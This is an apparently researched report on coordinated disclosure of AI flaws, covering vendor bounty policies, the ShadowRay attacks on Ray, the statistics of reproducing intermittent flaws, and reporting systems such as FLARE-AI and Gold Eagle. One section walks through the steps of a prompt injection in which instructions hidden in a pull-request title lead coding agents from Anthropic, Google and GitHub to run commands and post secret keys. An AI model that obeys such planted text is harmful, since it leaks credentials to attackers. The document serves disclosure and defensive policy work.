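| Silent | 115 | 44% | 66 with their own policies and 49 on bounty platforms, none of which have updated their policies for AI |
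| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | 96 with no channel and 7 that refuse AI reports outright |

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for most of that group. Only seven of its vendors considered AI flaws and excluded them, among them Tripadvisor and the Brazilian bank Nubank, which described its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 may be young companies that have not set up a security team. The boundaries between the profiles are also approximate, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI flaws add up to 53, five more than the 48 whose policies mention AI flaws.

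The 48 policies that mention AI flaws are also better in other ways. Of these, 67 per cent include a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against good-faith research, compared with 18 per cent of the policies that don't mention AI. About 65 per cent give a response time, compared with 31 per cent of the others. This is probably because large companies with experienced security teams write more complete policies and are also more likely to have thought about AI.

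A vendor's policy is only a rough guide to how it will handle a report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, is in the silent group, but it has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code on users' machines. Google, one of the nine vendors that most actively encourage AI reports, refused the report about hidden characters in Gemini. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe private bounty programmes, internal testing or the handling of individual reports.

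Their figures are most useful for understanding what happens before a report arrives. A finder can't report a flaw even to a well-meaning vendor without an address to write to, and may not bother if the policy doesn't mention the flaw. The rewards are somewhat encouraging. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

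### How the policies changed

The team used archived web pages to trace 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. The next, according to the study, was in 2020, when Asana, which makes work-planning software, began accepting reports of prompt injection. That date is hard to believe, because the study gives it as March in one place and June in another, and both are more than two years before prompt injection became widely discussed.

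Most of the policy changes came later, from seven companies in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Many first stated which AI products finders could test, and only afterwards specified rewards or kinds of flaw.

Piao and colleagues compared this history with academic research and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Researchers published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which attracted wide attention after ChatGPT launched.

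The incidents also differ from the flaws that vendors accept reports of. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents and misinformation another 15 per cent, yet only about 5 per cent of the 264 vendors accept reports of such problems. The database exaggerates the contrast because it relies heavily on news coverage. Journalists readily cover a chatbot that insults someone, but a vendor may fix a data leak before they hear of it. It is also doubtful whether a security team is the right group to judge a biased answer. Piao and colleagues insist only that vendors track these problems somewhere, not that they pay for the reports.

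A company that builds an app on another company's model may receive a report about a flaw in the model that it cannot fix. Piao and colleagues recommend that the company either forward such reports to the model's developer or tell finders which model it uses and where to write. If it closes the report because the flaw is in someone else's model, the developer and the other companies that use the model may never hear about it.

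### Why Anyscale said Ray had no flaw

Ray is an open-source system that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs, which can contain any code, through a web interface on the cluster's main machine. The standard open-source version did not check who submitted a job, so anyone who could reach the interface over a network could run their own code on the cluster.

The security company Bishop Fox reported the missing check and two other flaws to Anyscale, which develops Ray, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. The missing check received the identifier CVE-2023-48022. Two days after the identifier became public, Anyscale wrote in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had already fixed four of the five flaws researchers had recently published. It refused to treat the fifth, the missing check, as a vulnerability or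 even a bug.

Anyscale's argument was coherent. Ray exists to run code that users send from other machines, so anyone the operator lets into the cluster gains nothing by "exploiting" the job interface. Keeping strangers out was the operator's responsibility, and Ray's documentation told operators to put a firewall or similar control around the whole cluster. Anyscale also worried that people might rely on a password inside Ray and neglect the firewall, leaving other parts of the cluster open. But the company accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication (a check of who is connecting) in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

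The makers of vLLM and SGLang made much the same argument about their messaging ports. The argument holds as long as operators follow the instructions. Many Ray operators did not, and attackers noticed before the vulnerability had an identifier. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, dates the first attacks to September 2023.

### Two waves of attacks

Oligo Security, which later found the ShadowMQ flaws, discovered the first campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. Attackers were using other people's clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. Oligo's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* reports that the attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months and that hundreds of companies had left their clusters open.

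It is uncertain how many clusters attackers broke into. TechTarget quotes Oligo's researchers as saying that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, while Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation. Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, counted only 315 affected hosts in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), dated 28 March. Some owners may have closed their ports after Oligo's announcement two days earlier, and Oligo and Censys may have searched for different things.

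In November 2025, Oligo described another campaign, which may have been active since September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that the attackers hardly needed to break anything, because they submitted a job through the open interface and used Ray's own scheduling to run their program on every machine in the cluster. They limited the mining to about 60 per cent of the processors to make owners less likely to notice. They also shut down rival attackers' mining programs.

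Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers open to the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Not all of these were victims. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Still, warnings in Ray's documentation had clearly not kept Ray off the open internet.

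### How a dispute affects scanners

A vendor can contest an entry in the CVE catalogue, and the entry is then labelled "Disputed". The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022* shows this label above the description and includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant, so readers can see both sides and decide what to do.

Most companies learn about vulnerabilities from automatic scanners, and many scanners skip disputed entries, according to VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads*. In SC Media's *Flaw in Ray AI framework potentially leaks sensitive data of workloads*, Oligo's researchers said that many development teams did not realise the Ray flaw concerned them because Anyscale had disputed it.

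A scanner that does not skip the entry can still miss the problem. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a record in a format that scanners read, lists only Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, the two that Bishop Fox examined. Anyscale did not change the behaviour in the releases that followed, so a company running a later version could get a clean result from a scanner that checks for an exact match. A scanner that did flag Ray had no repaired version to recommend, as Lumelsky and Elbaz point out. The remedy was to change the network settings, which a tool that compares version numbers cannot check.

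The first attacks began two months before the entry existed, so the dispute did not cause them. The dispute may have made later attacks easier by keeping a warning from operators who depended on scanners. Nobody has measured how many operators would have acted on that warning.

### What Anyscale changed

After Oligo reported the 2024 attacks, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* acknowledges that the tool can miss open ports, because a company may route outside traffic to Ray in a way the tool cannot detect, and that a warning doesn't prove strangers can submit jobs. Anyscale planned to include the check in Ray 2.11, which it expected to release the following month.

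The authentication it had promised in 2023 took much longer, apparently about two years. When Lumelsky and Elbaz published on 18 November 2025, they still knew of no version that would solve the problem. From version 2.52.0, operators can require a token, a secret string that users must present before submitting work. The token is optional, so, as with AMD's protection against leftover data, an operator who doesn't know about the setting gets no benefit from it.

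Anyscale was receptive at first. It answered, fixed what it agreed was broken and explained why it would not fix the rest. Its explanation is a sound description of how Ray should be used. The delay after March 2024 is harder to defend, because by then the company knew that attackers were exploiting operators' mistakes. Anyscale's own paid hosting service already had authentication switched on, so the company evidently saw some value in the feature. Requiring tokens in the open-source version would presumably have interrupted some existing clusters until their owners set up the tokens, but that is a much smaller problem than strangers running code on those clusters.

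Piao and colleagues suggest that many data-science platforms lack a reporting channel because attackers find them harder to reach than a public chatbot. Ray is similar software, and its history is a reason for those vendors not to rely on their platforms being harder to reach.

### When the vendor can't reproduce the flaw

Anyscale could reproduce the behaviour in Bishop Fox's report every time and disagreed only about what to call it. Flaws in language models are often harder to reproduce because they appear only on some tries.

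Alder's engineer needed 99 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an image leak that worked 3 times in 100. For an attack that works once in 100 tries, solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1. She would therefore need 299 tries, and rarer flaws take far more:

| How often the attack works | Chance that 20 tries all fail | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
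| 1 in 10 | 12% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |

Testing a repair uses the same calculation in reverse. If the attack fails in all n tests after the change, the highest success rate p that is reasonably compatible with that result satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly −ln 0.05 ÷ n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests in which the attack always fails, she can be fairly confident that it works less than 1 per cent of the time. But it worked 1 per cent of the time before the repair, so 300 tests are barely enough to show any improvement. To show that she has cut the rate to a tenth of its original level, she needs about 3,000 tests without a successful attack.

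These numbers hold only if the finder and the engineer are testing the same thing. If the vendor has updated the model since the finder's test, or the engineer's account has different settings, the attack may never work for her. The finder can help by including the date and settings in the report, and the vendor can help by saying how many times it tried to reproduce the flaw before closing the report. If the vendor says it tried 20 times, the finder of a 1-in-100 flaw can see that the test was too short.

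A low success rate is also a poor reason to dismiss a flaw. An attacker who can automate the attack has the same 95 per cent chance of succeeding within 299 tries, and may need to succeed only once. A low success rate protects users better when every failed attempt is expensive or easy to notice.

Vendors also have to reject many reports for being wrong or trivial. According to Brown and Jaycox, Google acted on about the same share of reports for its AI products as for its other products, so a vendor that rejects an AI report is not necessarily prejudiced against AI flaws.

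The workload is growing because AI systems now find bugs faster than people can. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* describes how the largest programmes reacted in August 2026. Microsoft had paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, up from about $17 million to 344 the year before. Apple limited how many bugs each researcher could submit, and Google changed its bounty prices. A cap like Apple's saves time, but a finder could hold back a report about a flaw shared with other vendors to submit one that pays better.

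So far, well-staffed vendors seem to be coping. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI systems that look for vulnerabilities, reports that Google's Chrome browser team fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. It fixed those that named an AI system as the finder in 16 to 26 days. By contrast, maintainers fixed only 5 to 26 per cent of the reports that outsiders sent them in bulk, but that figure predates language models. A finder who uses AI to search many projects for one shared flaw may get better results by checking and reporting each case separately, though this takes far more work.

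### Three bounties and no public warning

Some vendors accept a report, pay for it and change the product without telling its users. In October 2025, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a prompt injection in one of Anthropic's coding tools, Claude Code Security Review. The tool runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automatic jobs when somebody proposes a change to a project's code. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control*, describes the attack:

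1. A project sets up Claude to review every pull request, as programmers call a proposed change, and gives it the secret keys it needs.
2. The attacker opens a pull request and writes instructions to Claude in its title.
3. The tool copies the title into Claude's prompt without filtering it.
4. Claude follows the instructions and runs a command that lists the programs on the machine, together with the secret keys stored in their settings.
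5. Claude posts the result as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker can read it.

Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test similar tools. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own secret key in a comment. GitHub's Copilot Agent had three extra defences, including a filter that removed keys from the settings, but Guan got past all of them. In the Copilot attack, the attacker hid the instructions in a part of a message that GitHub does not display. The attack also required a project member to assign the task to Copilot.

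| Vendor | Response to the report | Bounty | What it changed | CVE identifier or advisory by 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked the command used in the attack and added a warning to the documentation | None |
| Google | Accepted it | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | None |
| GitHub | Closed it as a known issue that staff could not reproduce, then reopened it | $500 | Announced no specific change, but said it was looking for ways to restrict access to the keys | None |

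SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the details of Google's change. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the identifiers and advisories were missing. None of the companies answered Lyons's questions.

GitHub reopened the report after Guan examined the agent's published code and showed that it contained a filter meant to prevent this leak. He did not have to argue about how often the attack worked. When a flaw is hard to reproduce, evidence of the mechanism can be more persuasive than another screenshot.

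None of the changes addressed the underlying problem, which is that the agents read text from strangers while holding secret keys and the power to run commands. Guan argues that blocking one command achieves little because others reveal the same information, though he did not try to fully bypass Anthropic's change. He recommends giving each agent only the tools and keys its task requires, which would prevent an attacker from running commands through a review tool that doesn't need that power.

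Anthropic replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and its documentation now advises projects to use it only on pull requests they trust. Anyscale had similarly said that Ray should run only on trusted networks. Anthropic's advice is sound, and GitHub's default settings withhold secret keys from pull requests that outsiders submit from their own copies of a project, so many projects were never at risk. But a change to the documentation and a payment of $100 seem too small a response to a vulnerability rated 9.4 out of 10.

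A new paragraph in the documentation reaches people who are installing the tool but is less likely to reach those who already use it. Guan told Lyons that some projects had pinned their set-up to a vulnerable version, which programmers do so that an update can't break their work unexpectedly. A public advisory would have given those users a reason to update or check their settings.

The vendors may have thought an identifier was pointless because they had no complete fix. *AI vendors' response to security flaws*, a commentary on the case, concedes that vendors cannot really fix some prompt injections. Ray's identifier also came without a repaired version, but it was still somewhat useful because it gave defenders a common name for the flaw and a page with instructions.

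Silence also affected other vendors. Guan, not Anthropic, reported the problem to Google and GitHub, and he believes it affects many other agents, including ones that read chat messages and email. There was no advisory, so unless someone told the makers of those agents privately, they could not have known about the attack until Guan published in April 2026, about six months after he first reported it to Anthropic.

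The practice continued after that publicity. In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security warned that the makers of OpenCode, another coding agent, had silently fixed a critical flaw that let attackers run code (Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*). Users of older versions did not know they needed to update, while an attacker could find the flaw by comparing versions.

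## FLARE-AI and other ways to send one report to every affected vendor

Aonan Guan reported his prompt injection to Anthropic, Google and GitHub one at a time. On 1 July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. It lets a finder write a single report and pick everyone who should receive it. At launch it was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

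### Earlier proposals

In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a version of CVD that also covers flaws with no attacker, such as biased answers. Hundreds of people tried it that year at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The organisers told participants what the model was for and which flaws counted, collected statistical evidence through one platform, and let an independent panel settle disputes. *FLARE-AI*, the paper on the reporting system, treats the event as proof that the process can work with many participants. But everyone there followed one set of rules, whereas a finder who reports a flaw in four companies' models may have to follow a different set for each company.

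*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem. The paper, which has 34 authors and grew out of a 2024 workshop, identifies three obstacles: AI researchers have no habit of reporting flaws, they have few places to report them, and the law does not protect outside testers. The group's summary, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), proposes that finders use a standard report and that vendors protect researchers and pay bounties for flaws. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone it concerns.

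Longpre later led the work on FLARE-AI, which supplies the standard report and some of the routing, but legal protection has to come from vendors or legislators.

### Safe harbour when several vendors have the flaw

Researchers who study ordinary software want vendors to promise them a safe harbour partly because copyright law restricts breaking into protected programs, and the US Copyright Office grants only limited exemptions for research. People who test AI models also have to break most vendors' usage policies, because showing that a model will give dangerous answers requires getting it to give some. A vendor could close a tester's account over this without going to court.

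Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that existing safe harbour promises help much with jailbreaks. Vendors often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so it is unclear whether a programme's safe harbour covers someone who reports one.

Shared flaws make this worse because a promise binds only the vendor that made it. Suppose a researcher finds the image leak in Alder's assistant and wants to know whether Birch's has it too. She has to test Birch's product under Birch's terms. Piao and colleagues found that safe harbours are far from universal, so she may well be protected for the first test but not the second. If she leaves the second test to Birch or a coordinator, she can tell Birch only that it might have a problem.

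FLARE-AI's designers encountered a small version of this worry. An early form had a field called "policy violations", for the rules that a flaw broke. Some of the people they consulted thought it read like a confession by the reporter. The designers renamed it "potential policy violations", but a completed report is still a written record of what the finder did.

### Twelve existing ways to report

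Before building the system, the team compared twelve reporting systems. Four were run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (which had two), and each accepted reports only about its own company's products. The other eight, including CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database, accepted reports about any company's system.

| Feature | Systems that had it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| A way to make reports public | 9 |
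| A process for sharing reports or coordinating disclosure | 8 |
| Anonymous reporting | 3 |
| A question about whether the flaw is already public | 2 |
| Guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 |

The eight systems with a process for sharing include Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's. But *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, so having a process doesn't necessarily mean that other affected vendors will learn of a flaw.

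The forms also varied greatly in length. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the one for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI had 53. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more. Developers told the team they need the exact version of the model, how the finder reached it and where the finder was, but most forms ask only for the model's name. The name alone may not be enough because the same model can behave differently on the vendor's website, through its API and inside another company's product.

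Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, CERT/CC and two bounty platforms. Finders generally wanted a short form, while recipients wanted a detailed one. No Chinese developer took part, although one of the jailbreaks CERT/CC handled in 2025 worked on DeepSeek's model as well as on American ones.

### Filling in a report

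A FLARE-AI report begins with three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the finder answers yes to the third question, the normal process stops and the finder gets directions to the proper authorities instead. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime whatever the finder's purpose, so a vendor's safe harbour would offer little protection.

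The finder's first two answers sort the report into one of four types. If harm has already happened, it is a security incident when an attacker was involved and a real-world incident otherwise. If no harm has happened yet, it is a vulnerability when an attacker could use the flaw and a hazard otherwise. The finder then sees only the questions for that type. This way, she doesn't have to decide whether a model's biased answer counts as a "vulnerability", which vendors themselves dispute.

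Only six items are required, though a full report can have up to 30 fields. Here is how the researcher might report the image leak after testing both Alder's and Birch's assistants. The companies, products and results are invented.

| Item | Status | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Required | No harm so far; an attacker could use it; no child sexual abuse material |
| Systems | Required | Alder Assistant 4.1 and Birch Chat 2 |
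| Description | Required | Hidden text on a web page makes the assistant put the user's conversation into the address of an image. Whoever controls that address receives the conversation. |
| Impact | Required | Loss of privacy |
| Date and time | Required | 1 March, 14:10 |
| Reporter | Identifier required, contact details optional | An email address |
| Access and location | Optional | Both vendors' own websites, from Canada |
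| Steps to reproduce | Optional | Open a new conversation and ask for a summary of the attached test page |
| Test results | Optional | Alder: 6 leaks in 200 tries. Birch: 14 leaks in 200 tries. |
| Session identifiers | Optional | One for each leak, so that engineers can find the logs |
| Publication | Optional | Not public yet; she hopes to publish in about 45 days |

Having few required fields will probably bring in more reports, but the optional ones matter a lot for flaws like this one. If the researcher filled in only the required fields, Alder's engineer would not know how rarely the attack works and might give up too soon. The publication plan is also optional, even though recipients told the team they need it to decide what to handle first. It might be better to require the test results whenever a finder indicates that a flaw appears only some of the time.

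### How the report gets to the vendors

The finished report is in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. A second version, in JSON-LD, also links each name to a shared definition, so that records of the same model can be matched across databases that use different labels. Conversion tools then reformat the report for each recipient, for example as a CERT/CC report or an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue.

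When the researcher names Alder Assistant and Birch Chat, the software looks up their developers and ticks both on a list of recipients. It adds others according to the type of flaw, such as CERT/CC for a vulnerability or an incident database if someone has suffered harm. She can change the selection before sending, or download the file and send it herself. In this case she would want to leave out any public database until the embargo ends.

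The software can select only the vendors whose products she names. Cedar's assistant has the same leak, but she hasn't tested it, so Cedar isn't on her list. The paper's sample report has this gap. It describes the model-stealing attack on commercial APIs and names OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system. Google also had to change its API because of that attack, but nothing in the sample would lead the software to select Google.

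CERT/CC can fill this gap. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the online system CERT/CC uses to run its cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's staff and a related team for AI incidents review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers. Lauren McIlvenny, who runs the AI team and advised on FLARE-AI, points out that a finder usually looks at one product and does not check whether others share the weakness. A finder who isn't sure how many products a flaw affects should therefore include CERT/CC among the recipients.

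### What the team has tested

The team asked security researchers to use early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers found some terms confusing, could not answer "unknown" to technical questions, and could not explain the files they uploaded. The team fixed these problems. This is decent evidence that an expert can complete the form.

Nobody has yet shown that vendors repair flaws faster when reports arrive this way. *FLARE-AI* leaves for future work whether the system increases the number of reports, saves vendors time or improves coordination. A fair test would report some shared flaws through FLARE-AI and others through the vendors' own forms, then compare how many affected vendors replied and how soon they acted.

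A month after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and noted that it depended on AI companies choosing to take part. It is unclear how many real reports have gone through it since.

Even if every connection worked, FLARE-AI could only deliver a report. xAI had a working email address but did not personally reply to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report. FLARE-AI's design does let recipients send status updates to the finder and any coordinator, which would at least show her who had opened a case, but a company that ignores email could ignore a FLARE-AI report too. Vendors may also insist on their own forms before they pay a bounty, and a finder who has signed one vendor's non-disclosure agreement may not be free to send the report to others.

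### Leaks and extra work for small vendors

*FLARE-AI* lists several risks of its approach. A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and people could misuse a system that sends messages to so many companies. Large companies can more easily afford to connect their software to it than small ones. Deciding what counts as a flaw involves judgments about how AI should behave, which some recipients will dispute.

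FLARE-AI's main protection against leaks is that it does not store reports by default. That removes the most obvious target, but each recipient still gets a copy. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent with three recipients and 18 per cent with ten. The real risk is unknown, and it surely differs between a vendor's security team and a shared inbox. Because adding recipients is easy, there is reason to choose them carefully. The planned connections for recipients would also let them search for reports and export them in bulk, which presumably requires somebody to keep copies.

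Small vendors can receive reports by email, so they don't have to build anything to take part. They will probably have more trouble with the number of reports. FLARE-AI saves the finder a day of filling in forms, but every recipient still has to reproduce the flaw in its own product. Security researchers warned the team that reports differing only in the wording of a prompt could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. Such software would help small vendors more than another data format would, especially now that finders use AI to search for flaws.

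### Sharing between AI companies

FLARE-AI is mainly for finders outside the companies. A vendor that discovers a shared flaw itself can also report it through the Frontier Model Forum if it is a member, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in advanced models (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities.

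Members have used it to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and this has helped them improve their safeguards, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026). The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, two of the concerns that might keep a company like Alder silent. If Alder and Birch were both members, Alder's engineer could describe the leak without first asking lawyers whether she may talk to a competitor.

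But the agreement allows members to share but doesn't require it, so Alder could still keep quiet. Outsiders also can't tell how often members share, because the update gives no numbers or examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. This seems a modest request, since a count of shared jailbreaks and the average time to block them would not help an attacker. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also describes developers voluntarily briefing governments and calls for clearer legal protections for those who share.

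### An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party organisation that would assess jailbreak reports as well as pass them on. Users and researchers could submit jailbreaks year-round after an identity check. Staff would grade each one by a common standard, and outside experts would check dangerous answers. The organisation would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards, the finder could publish and collect a bounty from a fund the developers pay into.

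This would remove the conflict that Boucher and Anderson saw with Trojan Source, where a finder who brought in a coordinator typically lost the bounty. It would also take grading away from the vendors. For each model, it would publish the number of jailbreaks it had received, their severity and how long the fixes took, so customers could compare vendors.

The organisation would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it a much more attractive target for attackers than a system that stores nothing. It would depend on funding from the companies whose models it graded. Identity checks would deter finders who want to stay anonymous. After the US government's order against Fable 5, developers may also hesitate to join a scheme that alerts governments immediately. However, an independent grade might have given Anthropic and the White House something to agree on.

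### Two US government projects

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Other industries, such as banking, have similar centres through which companies warn one another about attacks. The plan gave the task of setting it up to Homeland Security, the White House's cybersecurity office and an AI standards centre in the Commerce Department, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 government and industry were still discussing it. A senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told reporters he knew of no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)).

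The other project, Gold Eagle, moved much faster. President Trump ordered a cybersecurity clearinghouse on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse had begun taking in vulnerabilities. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Gold Eagle's staff check reports, keep several teams from scanning for the same flaw, and decide which repairs are most urgent.

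Gold Eagle mainly deals with flaws that people find by using AI, rather than flaws in AI systems. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes its intake system as a way for outsiders to report "AI-discovered vulnerabilities". The unsafe message handling in SGLang would fit that description if someone found it with a model, because it is an ordinary software flaw with an ordinary fix. A jailbreak would fit much less well, and a biased answer would not fit at all.

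Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the initiative coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, and that at launch the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data. Officials were still building a way to distribute reports without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. One of them said the project depended on a 2015 law, due to expire that September, that protects companies when they share threat information.

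That protection matters to possible contributors. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting its vulnerabilities. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they also thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first.

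### Who can use each route

| Route | Who may submit | Who receives | What the public learns | State of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations the finder selects | Whatever the finder or a recipient publishes | Demonstration, with few recipients connected at launch |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | General statements, with no cases or counts | In use since 2025 |
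| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Users and researchers, after an identity check | Affected developers and government bodies | Finders' accounts after the embargo, and statistics for each model | Proposal |
| AI-ISAC | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Under discussion in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Companies and outside finders | Government staff, then those who can repair or defend the software | No public reporting promised at launch | Taking reports since July 2026 |

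An outside finder with a jailbreak that works on several models can't submit it directly to the Forum, and Gold Eagle may not accept it. The remaining options are FLARE-AI, CERT/CC or separate messages to each vendor. A Forum member can report the jailbreak more easily, but its warning may not reach a small company or a Chinese developer whose models have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI and Gold Eagle both rely on VINCE. APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as an addition to that platform, and according to ExecutiveGov, CISA considered VINCE alone insufficient for the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI finds. Sharing a platform should make duplicates easier to spot, but CERT/CC's staff still have to work out which vendors a flaw affects and get them to answer. With SGLang, they knew whom to contact and still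 got no reply. If new forms bring CERT/CC many more reports without more staff to follow them up, some vendors may hear about shared flaws later than they do now.

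## How long to wait, and who must by law pass a report on

When a report reaches every affected vendor, the vendors still have to agree on when to publish. In the invented example, on 10 March Alder had a fix for the image leak, Birch was still working on one and Cedar had not answered. The parties could publish as planned, extend the embargo, or announce the flaw and hold back the details an attacker would need.

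Extending the embargo would give Cedar time, but users of all three products would stay uninformed for longer, and an attacker might find the flaw in the meantime.

Holding back details was once a reasonable compromise, but it now protects users less. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes repairing a flaw in cohttp, an open-source web library. Minutes after he published the proposed repair, he saw requests in his web server logs trying to exploit that exact flaw. He also found that his own AI agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of the flaw. The image leak would be just as easy to guess, because a one-line summary of it gives away most of the attack. A bare notice that someone has found a new jailbreak reveals much less, since attackers already assume that jailbreaks exist.

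### A toy calculation of the risk

Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each day of finding the flaw independently. This figure is invented, and the true one will differ from flaw to flaw. The chance that the attacker has not found the flaw after n days is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that they have is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Length of embargo | Chance that the attacker has found the flaw |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 26% |
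| 45 days | 36% |
| 60 days | 45% |
| 90 days | 60% |
| 300 days | 95% |

Some fixes for the leak in graphics chips took well over 300 days, so an embargo that waited for the slowest vendor would probably have failed.

Publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker at once, so the table alone doesn't justify a short embargo. Suppose Cedar needs 30 more days and no attacker has found the flaw yet. If the parties publish now, attackers will know about it for all 30 days. If they wait, the expected number of days on which an attacker knows is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵈ for d from 1 to 30, which is about 4, so waiting is much safer for Cedar's customers.

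Publishing lets customers protect themselves, for example by turning off images. If half of them did so immediately, publishing would expose the average customer for 15 days, which is still worse than the 4 days from waiting. But if the attacker's daily chance of finding the flaw were 10 per cent, waiting would expose the average customer for about 21 days, and publishing would be better.

The calculation is crude. It assumes one attacker who knows about the flaw is as dangerous as all of them, which exaggerates the harm from waiting. It also assumes Cedar takes 30 days either way, although publicity might make it hurry. Still, it shows why people who disagree about how often others rediscover a flaw also disagree about deadlines.

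### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described new ways of timing disclosure. Both apply to bugs that people find in ordinary software with the help of AI, rather than to flaws in AI models.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for vulnerabilities in other people's software, mainly open-source projects. On 16 November it announced shorter deadlines for these reports in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026):

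| Step | Old policy | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
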